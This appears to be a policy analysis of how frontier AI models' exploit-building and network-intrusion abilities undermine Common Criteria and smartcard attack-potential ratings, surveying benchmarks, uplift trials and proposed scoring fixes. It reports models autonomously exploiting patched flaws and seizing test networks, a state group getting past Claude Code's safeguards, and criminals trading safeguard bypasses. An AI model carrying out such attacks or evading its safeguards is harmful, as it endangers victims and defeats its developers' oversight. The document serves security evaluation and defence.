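The other benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 repaired flaws from open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each model gets a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and two hours to exploit it. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%) and Opus 4.6 in 15. Including successes through other flaws, the totals are 226 and 36. Mechanical Phish exploited a similar share of the much simpler programs in DARPA's 2016 final, although it had to find the bugs itself. In both tests the usual defences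 were missing or switched off.

Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, though ExploitBench's creators checked the results on their benchmark. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks and also found a major advance in exploit building. Other models soon showed similar ability to Mythos Preview. In a joint British and American government test published in July 2026, the most capable closed models averaged 20 successes on 41 tasks, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The model under assessment had none, so the skill was still far from universal.

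### From a patch to an exploit

When a developer releases a patch, anybody can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong. Using that information to build an attack is much like building one from a new research paper, so these tests come close to ENISA's description of an expert. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say in *CyberBinGym* that this work traditionally took substantial expertise and often days or weeks.

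*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) timed Anthropic's models on flaws that Mozilla and Microsoft had already fixed. Wijayadi and colleagues set their agents a harder task. The agents received 100 pairs of compiled programs from 53 open-source projects, with one vulnerable and one patched program in each pair, but no source code or description of the flaw.

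| Target | Model | Working exploits | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Mythos Preview | 8 | First in under an hour; all in about 12 hours |
| 21 Windows flaws | Mythos Preview | 8 that gave the attacker higher privileges | All within 18 hours; under $2,000 each |
| 100 pairs of compiled programs | GPT-5.6 | 20 | Budget of 1,000 model calls per attempt |
| The same 100 pairs | Claude Opus 5 | 6 | As above |
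| The same 100 pairs | Kimi K3 | 0 | As above |

The Firefox figures come from Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026), which also reports that the other models in that test built four exploits in total. The Windows count comes from SecurityWeek. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* gives the price and a higher Windows count, 18 of the 21 flaws. The first took 31 minutes. The ten that SecurityWeek doesn't count were probably demonstrations that trigger a flaw without giving the attacker anything useful.

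Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the Windows flaws. Those ratings are predictions of what attackers will do, so a laboratory exploit doesn't prove them wrong. But an evaluator who skips an attack because it looks too difficult makes a similar judgement, and Mythos Preview's results suggest such judgements now need testing.

Users seldom install patches as fast as these exploits appeared. SecurityWeek reports that Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of the devices in a managed fleet. Mozilla published the first Firefox patch in the test 18 days before it released the repaired browser. Such gaps are common in open-source software. *PoCEvolve* (2026) found that developers had fixed 97.1% of the vulnerabilities in its dataset before disclosure, with a median gap of 18 days. Its system used language models to write demonstrations of the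 flaws from their fixes, at an average cost of 3 to 25 cents per flaw. A complete exploit for the Linux kernel, which used to require a specialist, now costs hundreds of dollars, according to *Aftershock* (2026).

Building exploits remains difficult for compiled programs. GPT-5.6 recovered the flaw in 88% of the pairs but exploited only 20%. Many failed attempts got no further than reproducing a crash. When Wijayadi and colleagues turned on standard defences, GPT-5.6 could exploit only two of the 20 programs it had exploited before. Access to the patch raised the success rate from 10% to 25% on a subset of 20 tasks, but an attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no patch to study.

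### How long the same work would take an expert

AISI also measures skill by comparing AI with people. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% on average by the time of the report. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete a task that typically requires more than ten years of experience.

For a finer measure, researchers estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* requires an 80% success rate and allows each model up to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

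In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend by so much that AISI's tasks could no longer measure them properly. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, which would take experts 8 to 12 hours each, on every attempt.

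A 12-hour task is still worth no points for elapsed time in the CEM. The attacks that decide high ratings take experts months, much longer than any task in these tests. If the horizon was exactly 12 hours in May 2026 and kept doubling every 4.7 months, a five-month attack like the one in Example A, about 850 hours of work, would come within reach in the autumn of 2028. The true date is probably earlier, because the models had not reached their limit at 12 hours, the length of the longest task. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

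AISI's simulated networks require longer chains of work. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them, the network of a small, weakly defended company, in six of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

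The models received only the goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes them doing their own security research, devising new techniques and building or repairing their own tools. This behavior fits ENISA's description of an expert better than any benchmark score does. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

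The test had weaknesses that helped the models. A misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services.

### What less skilled people achieve

A model that can do an expert's work doesn't necessarily let a novice do it. The best controlled evidence is a randomised trial that the research institute RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial gave 157 people three multi-step attacks to complete, and half the participants had AI models while the other half did not (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

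AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they offer only weak support for the idea that AI helps novices more. AI helped most on the opening questions, where it may have taught people enough to keep going.

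That result went out of date within months. In April 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck. People in the trial had up to eight hours for the harder challenges and usually failed.

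The models had improved, but the user's role had also changed. People in the trial had to understand a chatbot's advice, carry it out and work out what had gone wrong, whereas an agent does all of that itself. The retest is good evidence that these challenges no longer need an expert. It is weaker evidence about how a beginner would do, because the people typing the simple prompts were researchers. Some of the times may also be too short, because one model took advantage of progress that another had left behind on a target.

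Forescout, a security company, used naive prompts to imitate an inexperienced attacker. In its 2025 tests, 93% of models failed at building exploits. In 2026, four of eight agents exploited a simple practice program, and two of them, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also exploited a harder one. These were training exercises, much easier to exploit than a modern browser. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. However, Anthropic doesn't say how often such requests failed, and software engineers have more relevant knowledge than a layman.

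Some evidence suggests that AI helps skilled people more than less skilled ones. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, in a three-day hacking contest. Elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, compared with up to 1.4 times across all participants, and less skilled teams did worse with AI (SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026)). Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that used them may have differed in other ways. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of people taking programs apart to see how they work, found that AI brought novices to an expert's level of comprehension, but that experts were still essential for checking its output.

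Both findings predate the strongest agents and are compatible with RAND's retest. An expert gains more from AI on problems that the AI can't finish alone, because somebody has to notice and correct its mistakes. Once an agent can finish the whole task, the user's skill matters much less. As models improve, agents can complete more attacks on their own.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to convert benchmark results into an attacker's chance of success. They showed cybersecurity experts five hacking challenges that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each challenge, the experts estimated the chance that a cybercrime group would succeed in creating and deploying malware if it used an AI model that could reliably solve that challenge but no harder ones.

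The estimates start from a criminal group that succeeds 25% of the time without AI. Experts raised that figure to 30–35% with the models available at the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Models that complete 12-hour tasks probably belong in the higher range. But only seven experts answered every question, in a two-hour workshop, and they disagreed widely. Because the group was already capable without AI, the estimates are better evidence of how much AI helps capable attackers than of whether it can replace skill.

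### What real attackers do with AI

The best-known case involves a capable attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had got past Claude Code's safeguards (Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*). The group used it to build a semi-autonomous attack agent, according to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* by IAPS, a policy research institute. IAPS notes that the stages of such an operation normally take human operators hours or days. The campaign is evidence that AI saves skilled people time, but it doesn't show that unskilled people could have done the same.

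Evidence about beginners comes from criminal forums. Forescout found more scepticism about AI there in 2025 than a year later, when it saw experienced members coaching newcomers in using AI for phishing, spreading password-stealing programs, and testing networks for weaknesses. Forum members had mostly given up on models built for crime and preferred commercial ones or models they could run themselves. Most of what the newcomers were learning is simpler than building an exploit. Investigators also have trouble learning more than this, because they can seldom tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit recovered after an attack.

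The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI could help with many steps of an attack but could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people (TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). Zero Energy shows that this conclusion no longer holds for networks without active defenders. The report's description of agents losing track of their progress and failing to recover from simple errors no longer fits the strongest models.

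### Safeguards and the skills that remain

The most impressive results come from models that attackers can't readily use in the form that was tested. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability and released it with safeguards, but AISI tested it with those safeguards switched off. Wijayadi and colleagues also ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled.

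Safeguards slow people down. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up attempts. In Forescout's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks. But forum members trade ways around the safeguards that Forescout says still work. Kimi K2.5, which completed both exploit tasks, is an open-weight model, so an attacker can run it without asking a company for access. Limits on access therefore do more to delay less skilled attackers than to keep skill necessary. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months.

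Attackers also have to judge whether a model's findings are real. Forescout asked eight models to find serious flaws in OpenNDS, a program used in Wi-Fi access points, and ran each one five times. Only five of the 40 runs succeeded, and 28 of the runs reported flaws that did not exist or that nobody could exploit. A beginner would struggle to pick out the real flaws. But in a later experiment, Forescout gave a second agent a running copy of the program to test six reported flaws. The agent discarded four, and the other two were real. An attacker with a copy of the product can do the same, because it doesn't take an expert to confirm that an exploit works. Judgement matters more against a live system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

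An attacker still has to choose a target, get access to it and turn a break-in into money or intelligence. Another paper called *SoK*, a 2026 review of AI and critical infrastructure, says that attackers of such infrastructure still need access and operational judgement, and that attacks on industrial equipment depend on knowledge of the site. Anthropic likewise says that turning its Windows exploits into a real campaign would take further work. These obstacles protect victims but do little for a product's rating, because an evaluator scores the effort of breaking the product's security functions, not of profiting from the break-in afterwards.

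### The expertise each attack now needs

The levels below apply to an attacker who has one of the strongest models of late 2026 and has bypassed its safeguards. This is the cautious assumption for an evaluator.

| Attack | Expertise without AI | Expertise with AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a known flaw against unpatched software | Proficient | Layman | Fairly high. RAND's agents needed no security knowledge from the user, but the targets were practice systems. |
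| Building an exploit from a patch, with public source code | Expert | Proficient | Fairly high for browsers, where Mythos Preview succeeded repeatedly. |
| Building an exploit from a patch, with compiled code only | Expert | Proficient for some flaws, expert for the rest | Moderate. Success rates were low, but the models tested were not the newest. |
| Finding and exploiting a new flaw in public source code | Expert | Proficient | Moderate. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's account of its own engineers. |
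| Taking over a network with no active defenders | Expert | Proficient | Fairly high for small networks like Zero Energy. |
| Taking over a network whose defenders respond | Expert | Expert | Low. The published tests left the defenders out. |

An expertise level of "Proficient" may be too high for some of these attacks. The attacker still has to install the product, set up an agent and notice when it has stalled, but AI can help with these tasks too.

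The low success rates on compiled code understate the risk to a product, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. If a model has a 20% chance of exploiting each flaw in a product, and the chances are independent, five flaws give it a 67% chance of at least one working exploit. An evaluator who awards expert points because the model usually fails on any single flaw would be wrong for about two-thirds of such products.

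## What happens to a product's score when an AI model does the work?

Neither the CEM's scale nor the smartcard scale has an entry for an AI model, so an evaluator who wants to count one has to treat it as equipment, expertise or a saving of time. Suppose a model helps somebody break the network program in Example A within a week. If the evaluator treats the model as an ordinary tool used by a proficient person, the attack scores 4 points and the product gets no rating. The same attack scores 14 points if the evaluator treats the model as rare equipment used by an expert, and the product then qualifies for AVA_VAN level 3.

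### Equipment, expertise or time

An AI model fits most naturally under equipment. ENISA defines equipment as the hardware, software, or cloud and online services that an attack requires, so a model used over the internet qualifies. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) doesn't mention online services but does include software.

The number of points an AI model receives in the CEM depends mostly on who can get it. Equipment with controlled distribution is bespoke, so Claude Mythos Preview would receive 7 points because, as CERT-EU notes, Anthropic chose not to release it publicly. A model that anybody can subscribe to is standard equipment and receives no points.

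The thousand runs that Anthropic's team used to search OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. A machine at that price would be specialised equipment under ENISA's price bands, which break at €10,000 and €200,000. But those bands apply to smartcards, so a software evaluator could use them only by analogy. They also refer to the purchase price of a tool, which ENISA distinguishes from the cost of an attack. The bill for running a model is a cost of the attack, so on a strict reading it adds no points. An evaluator who finds that too harsh could compare a thousand agents working at once to the CEM's "hundreds of PCs linked across the Internet", which is specialised equipment worth 4 points.

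Counting the model as expertise is harder to justify, because the CEM describes the attacker as one or more persons. An evaluator might still award the 6 points for an expert on the grounds that the attack takes an expert's skill, whoever or whatever supplies it. But skill that anyone can rent by the hour isn't scarce in the way a human expert's is. Scoring the expertise of the person using the model fits the definitions better. Under ENISA's definition, someone who can operate off-the-shelf tools with the help of a manual is proficient.

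ENISA says that using the most expensive tools efficiently takes either very long experience or an operator hired together with the equipment, so it expects the points for expertise and equipment to be roughly consistent. An AI agent is equipment that also does the operator's work. An evaluator who applied ENISA's expectation mechanically would assume that a restricted model needs an expert user, although the agents in RAND's retest needed no security knowledge from the people who started them.

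The third option is to keep the human expert in the calculation and enter a shorter time. This treats the model like a fuzzer and is right when the model speeds up an expert without replacing one. An expert who uses a public model and finishes within a week scores 7 (1 for time and 6 for expertise).

A real attack using AI may change all three factors at once. When one factor can substitute for another, evaluators following the CEM should use the less "expensive" combination for the exploitation phase.

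### Example A with three kinds of model

The table assumes that a proficient person runs agents on the program's public source code and has a working attack within a week. That is plausible, because Anthropic reports that its own engineers left a model running overnight and had an exploit by morning. Nobody has shown that this works reliably on a product chosen in advance, so a week is a worst case, which the CEM calls for when evaluators estimate time. The table allows two weeks for the open-weight model because the best such models are weaker.

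| Model the attacker uses | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Attack potential needed | Highest AVA_VAN level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 0 | 21 | High | 4 |
| Restricted to selected users | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 | Enhanced-Basic | 2 |
| Public | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | Basic | None |
| Open-weight, on rented computers | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | Basic | None |
| Open-weight, on specialised computers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | Basic | None |

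The last two rows differ because large models need powerful hardware. ENISA counts a high-end graphics card as standard equipment, but a server full of them could easily cost more than €10,000. The row for rented computers is the better guide because cloud services also count as equipment, and ENISA lets evaluators reconsider a "bespoke" classification when attackers can rent the machine. The choice of row doesn't change the result, since even 9 points is below the 10 a product needs for any rating.

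Public models have safeguards that may block requests for help with an attack. An evaluator could add a week for getting around them, which would raise the public model's total from 4 to 5. The evaluator wouldn't need to add this week for an open-weight model, because no company controls access to it.

### Which assumptions decide the result

One week is a guess, so the table below shows how much the result depends on it. Each cell gives the total for Example A and the highest level the product could claim. "Public" covers any model that counts as standard equipment, including an open-weight model run on rented computers.

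| The attack takes up to | Proficient user, public model | Expert user, public model | Proficient user, restricted model | Expert user, restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4 (none) | 7 (none) | 11 (level 2) | 14 (level 3) |
| Two weeks | 5 (none) | 8 (none) | 12 (level 2) | 15 (level 3) |
| One month | 7 (none) | 10 (level 2) | 14 (level 3) | 17 (level 3) |
| Two months | 10 (level 2) | 13 (level 2) | 17 (level 3) | 20 (level 4) |
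| Three months | 13 (level 2) | 16 (level 3) | 20 (level 4) | 23 (level 4) |

Access to the model affects the product's rating most. Moving from a public model to a restricted one raises the rating in every row, whoever the user is, while the user's expertise changes it in only half of the comparisons. Attacks that take one week and two weeks give the same rating in every column, but the rating differs greatly between attacks that take weeks and those that take months.

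With a restricted model, the program keeps its original level 4 only if the attack still takes an expert more than a month or a proficient user more than two months. With a public model, the attack would have to take a proficient user more than five months.

The 23 points in the bottom right corner are more than the 21 that an expert scores without AI. The evaluator would therefore keep the 21, because the successful attack with the fewest points sets the rating. Adding AI attackers can lower a product's score but cannot raise it, as long as the evaluator keeps the human attack on the list.

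A single point that depends on the evaluator's judgement can also decide the result. Suppose an AI company opens its restricted model to several thousand vetted security teams. That is more than a handful of partners but far fewer than the public, so an evaluator might choose a value between specialised (4) and bespoke (7), as the CEM permits. If the evaluator gives equipment 6 points, a proficient user's one-week attack scores 10 and the product qualifies for level 2, but with 5 points the attack scores 9 and the product fails at every level. The difference would come from the evaluator's judgement of another company's access policy, not from the product.

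The smartcard guidance contains a rule that would make this worse if a scheme copied it for software. ENISA says that using bespoke equipment should lead to at least a Moderate attack potential, which means 14 points or more on the CEM's scale. Example A would then keep level 3 while the model remained restricted, even if the attack took an afternoon, and lose its rating altogether once the model became public.

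### Counting the same help twice

The 14 points for an expert with a restricted model may count the same skill twice. If the model supplies the skill, the evaluator has already counted it in the 7 points for equipment and counts it again by adding 6 for an expert. ENISA's rule against counting specially developed software twice should apply to models as well.

If a person who is proficient but not an expert could carry out the attack with the model, the right total for a week's work is 11. If the model produces only a crash and an expert has to turn it into an exploit, the attacker needs both the model and the expert, and the right total is 14.

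The opposite mistake, combining scores from different attackers, makes a product look weaker than it is. Suppose an expert with a public model needs a month for the attack (4 + 6 = 10), while a proficient person with the same model needs two months (7 + 3 = 10). Either way the product qualifies for level 2. An evaluator who combines the expert's time with the proficient person's skill score gets 4 + 3 = 7, and the product fails, even though a proficient person can't finish the attack in a month. This error is easy to make with published test results, because one test may measure how fast experts work with a model and another how well beginners do with it.

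### The score falls while the product stays the same

The rating of the program in Example A can fall without any change to the program. It starts at 21 points and drops to 11 when a restricted model becomes capable of the attack. It then drops to 4 if the company opens the model to everyone, or to about 5 if somebody else publishes a downloadable model that can do the same work. This second drop happens only because more people can use the capability.

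The second drop follows the first quickly. On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the leading closed models from that much earlier. Six to seven months before the estimate is mid-March to mid-April 2026, around the time Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners. The dates are too close for this figure alone to show whether a downloadable model had caught up with Mythos Preview by October.

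Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly shorter gap with slightly older models. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. One of AISI's two tests had 70 tasks, ranging from non-technical work to expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On that test, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

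Both estimates compare average scores over many tasks, and a model may match an older one on average while lagging behind at the skill an attack needs. Mythos Preview stood out most at building exploits, so that skill could have been the last to spread. But on 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. These attacks started from a fix, which shows where the flaw is, whereas the attacker in Example A has to find it. Still, this was expert work in the spring, and by autumn a downloadable model could do some of it for far less than ENISA's price limit for standard equipment.

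Many evaluations take longer than six or seven months. If a laboratory gave Example A 7 points because only a restricted model could do the work, those points might no longer apply by the time the certification body issued the certificate.

In the EU scheme, the certification body already sets a date after which inventing a new type of attack earns no points. A similar date could apply to models. The points for a restricted model would lapse when a comparable one became public, or after six months at the latest.

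The comparison is imperfect because the existing rule leaves unchanged the points for equipment and for applying the method to a particular product, while a public model reduces those as well. The rule also takes effect only when officials who know about an attack decide to treat it as common knowledge, whereas an open-weight model has its effect as soon as it is published. Changing the tables takes even longer. According to the document history in ENISA's guidance, the first EU version dates from October 2022, and the European Commission adopted it at the end of January 2024. At the current rate, open-weight models would have caught up with the leading closed models of the day twice in those 15 months.

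### Proposals for counting AI

The most explicit attempt to measure how much AI helps an attacker comes from Kiel University of Applied Sciences. Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, divide an attack on a known vulnerability into four steps: finding victims, preparing the malicious package, delivering it and triggering the flaw. For each step, an analyst asks up to three yes-or-no questions and stops at the first yes. Does a ready-made AI tool exist? If not, is there data to train one? If not, could an attacker generate such data automatically? The step's score is the number of times the answer was no, from 0 to 3. The score for the vulnerability v is the lowest of the four:

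GOE(v) = min(score₁, score₂, score₃, score₄)

A score of 0 means an attacker can use AI with very little effort. One worked example is a flaw in the login page of a service-desk program. The first three steps score 2, 0 and 0, and the analyst skips the fourth, so the result is 0. The other example is a flaw that lets a user crash a network switch by typing a certain command. Finding a victim scores 3 because outsiders can't see which companies own the switch. The analyst skips the other three steps, and the result is 3.

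Taking the minimum is a poor choice for a security rating because an attacker has to complete every step, so the hardest one determines the effort. If AI makes three steps easy and is useless for the fourth, the formula still gives 0. Since language models can now help with at least one step of almost any attack, nearly every vulnerability would score 0. The switch avoids a 0 only because of the skipped steps. Mehra and colleagues count simple rule-based automation as a ready-made tool, and typing one command is easy to automate. By their own rule, triggering the flaw should therefore score 0, which would give the whole vulnerability a 0.

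The method also assumes an attacker with unlimited resources and all the necessary skills, which are what attack potential is supposed to measure. It does not distinguish between a restricted model and a public one, and it starts from a flaw that somebody has already found. Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that their design still needs testing against real attacks. At most, an evaluator could use the three questions to choose which residual vulnerabilities to score again.

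Officials at Italy's national cybersecurity agency have tried to automate the points calculation. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, want to spare laboratories from scoring every newly published flaw by hand. They start from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score that accompanies most published vulnerabilities. Part of it measures how easy a flaw is to exploit:

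exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each term is a fixed number. Attack vector, for instance, is 0.85 if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and 0.2 if the attacker has to touch the device. The result runs from 0.12 to 3.89. Malacario and colleagues then draw a straight line that gives 24 CEM points to the least exploitable flaws and 0 to the most exploitable:

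attack potential ≈ 24.77 − 6.37 × exploitability

They tested the line on 20 vulnerabilities that one evaluator at the agency's laboratory had scored by hand. It chose the right band for 12 of them and put four too low and four too high. A conventional regression line also got 12 right, but it could never produce a High result. The four overestimates are the dangerous errors, although the paper treats them as less serious. They could lead an evaluator to classify an exploitable flaw as residual and leave it alone.

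Even with a better fit, the formula would not account for AI. Its inputs describe the flaw and stay constant over time, so the result would be the same before and after the release of a public model that could exploit the flaw. The formula also gives no points for finding the flaw, reasonably, since a published flaw has already been found. But Example A's points come largely from finding it. If Example A's flaw were reachable over a network, needed no privileges or action by the victim, and had low attack complexity, the formula would give it about 0 points. With high attack complexity, it would get about 11.

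Malacario and colleagues suggest adding EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. This would add some information about actual attackers, though the probability of an attack is different from the effort it takes.

GlobalPlatform's working group on attacks is the closest to rewriting the scale for software. In his May 2026 slides, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, the group's chair, O'Donoghue (2026), complains that evaluators apply the smartcard tables to products the tables weren't designed for, because few other methods exist. The tables emphasise physical attacks and numbers of samples, which are of little use for rating remote attacks on connected devices, and they barely cover attacks that chain several flaws together.

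The slides sketch three levels of resistance defined by the work an attacker does. A product with low resistance withstands basic code analysis and simple fuzzing with public tools. At the medium level, the attacker has significant expertise on the target and uses more advanced fuzzing and adapted tools, but has limited time. At the advanced level, the attacker has high expertise and significant time, and looks for flaws that require a deep understanding of the implementation to find. The slides list "Agentic AI (new topic)" among the things that affect time.

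The three levels are based on the assumption that deep understanding takes skilled people a long time, but an agent that reads source code can do deep analysis in limited time for a user with little expertise. O'Donoghue's distinction between general skill in software analysis and prior experience with a particular developer's designs and defences would help. Models have made the general skill easy to obtain wherever they can be used, but experience with a design that is not public may stay scarce for longer.

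The International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome in autumn 2026 included a panel on AI and cybersecurity evaluation. The panel's abstract, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, lists the "calculation of attack potential" among the things that AI is reshaping, alongside evaluation methods and assurance activities. The conference agenda, ICCC (2026), names the head of Italy's certification body as the panel's leader and Malacario as a panelist. Neither document proposes point values or a rule for AI attackers. The abstract of Malacario's own talk, ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), argues that roles and processes should evolve but need not be replaced.

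AI is the product under evaluation in both of the new standards that the panel's abstract mentions, though their titles could mislead. The responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), lists ISO/IEC 25959 as "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology" and says that ISO/IEC 26160 will extend the Common Criteria to the evaluation of AI functionality. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the editors of 25959 are working out how much effort it takes to attack a model, for example by corrupting its training data. A laboratory will need other guidance to score a model used against a firewall.

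### Do the scales already allow for this?

A defender of the scales could argue that none of these proposals is necessary. The CEM already assumes the worst case for time, allows for adjusted point values and freely distributed attack tools, and lets a certification body require a different method. An evaluator could score Example A at 4 points under the current manual.

This is correct, so the scales can accommodate AI sooner than the pace of revising the standard would suggest. But under the same manual, an evaluator can give the same week's work 7, 8, 11 or 14 points, depending on whether they think the attacker needs an expert and whether they count the model as standard, specialised or bespoke. The instruction to assume the worst case applies only to time, so it settles neither question. Buyers compare certificates from different laboratories, and a score is of little use for that if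 it can vary by two levels with the evaluator's view of AI.

Certification bodies could settle most of them in a page of guidance. They could tell evaluators to treat any public or downloadable model as standard equipment, to give expertise points only for what the human user must know, and to attach an expiry date to points for restricted models. This would make scoring consistent, but it would also limit how high some products could score. If a proficient user with a public model can carry out the attack, a product with public code and unlimited access can score at most 22 points (19 for time and 3 for expertise), even when the attack takes years. Level 5 requires 25. To reach it, the developer would have to show that the attack still needs a human expert, or make the attack depend on something other than time and skill, such as secret information, limited access or special equipment.

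## Do ratings of smartcards and other hardware hold up better?

Hardware ratings hold up better because part of the effort they count is physical. To attack a smartcard, an attacker has to obtain cards, buy or rent laboratory equipment and connect each card to it. An AI model can plan this work and interpret the measurements, but the attacker still needs the cards and the equipment. The points for samples and equipment therefore stay in the total even when a model saves time or replaces an expert.

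### Rescoring a card attack

In Example B, an expert took more than a month to work out the attack on a smartcard. If a model let a proficient person do it in under a week, the identification score would drop by 3 points for time and 3 for expertise, lowering the total from 22 to 16. The card's rating would fall from Enhanced-Basic to Basic, or from AVA_VAN level 3 to level 2.

The card's loss of 6 points is modest compared with the network program in Example A, which lost 17 of its 21 points to a public model. But the card's remaining 16 points are the minimum for any rating. The card would fail if working out the attack took less than a day or if a layman could repeat it. It would also fail if a cheap oscilloscope could replace the expensive one, because standard equipment scores 4 points fewer than specialised equipment over the two phases.

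Real cards usually have to withstand more than the card in Example B. A draft European standard, *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), covers chips and operating systems designed to resist Moderate or High attackers (level 4 or 5).

Such a card might face an attack like Example C. An expert alters the wiring inside the chip with a high-end focused ion beam, guided by design documents that the developer classes as critical. Working out the attack takes more than a month and between 30 and 100 chips, because many break. Repeating it takes another expert up to a week, the same kind of machine and between 10 and 30 chips. The table adds the points for identification and exploitation.

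| Rating factor | B, no AI | B, AI does the analysis | C, no AI | C, AI does the analysis | C, AI also works out the secret design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Expertise | 7 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 16 | 39 | 36 | 30 |
| Resists attackers up to | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | High | High | Moderate |

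Example C loses only 3 points when AI does the analysis, even if identification then takes less than a week. It keeps its points for expertise because ENISA counts the ability to run a focused ion beam as expert skill, even when the attack is simple and well documented. If the attacker could rent the machine and the evaluator therefore treated it as specialised equipment, the total would fall by another 4 points to 32, which is still High.

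The last column is less reassuring because the card would score 30, one point short of High, if a model could also work out what the secret documents contain.

### Machine learning in side-channel attacks

A side-channel attack recovers a secret, such as a key, from a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. The attacker records these signals many times and uses statistics to separate the effect of the key from the noise. According to BSI's *Side-Channel Resistance*, the attacker needs more recordings and more expensive measuring equipment when the chip leaks less.

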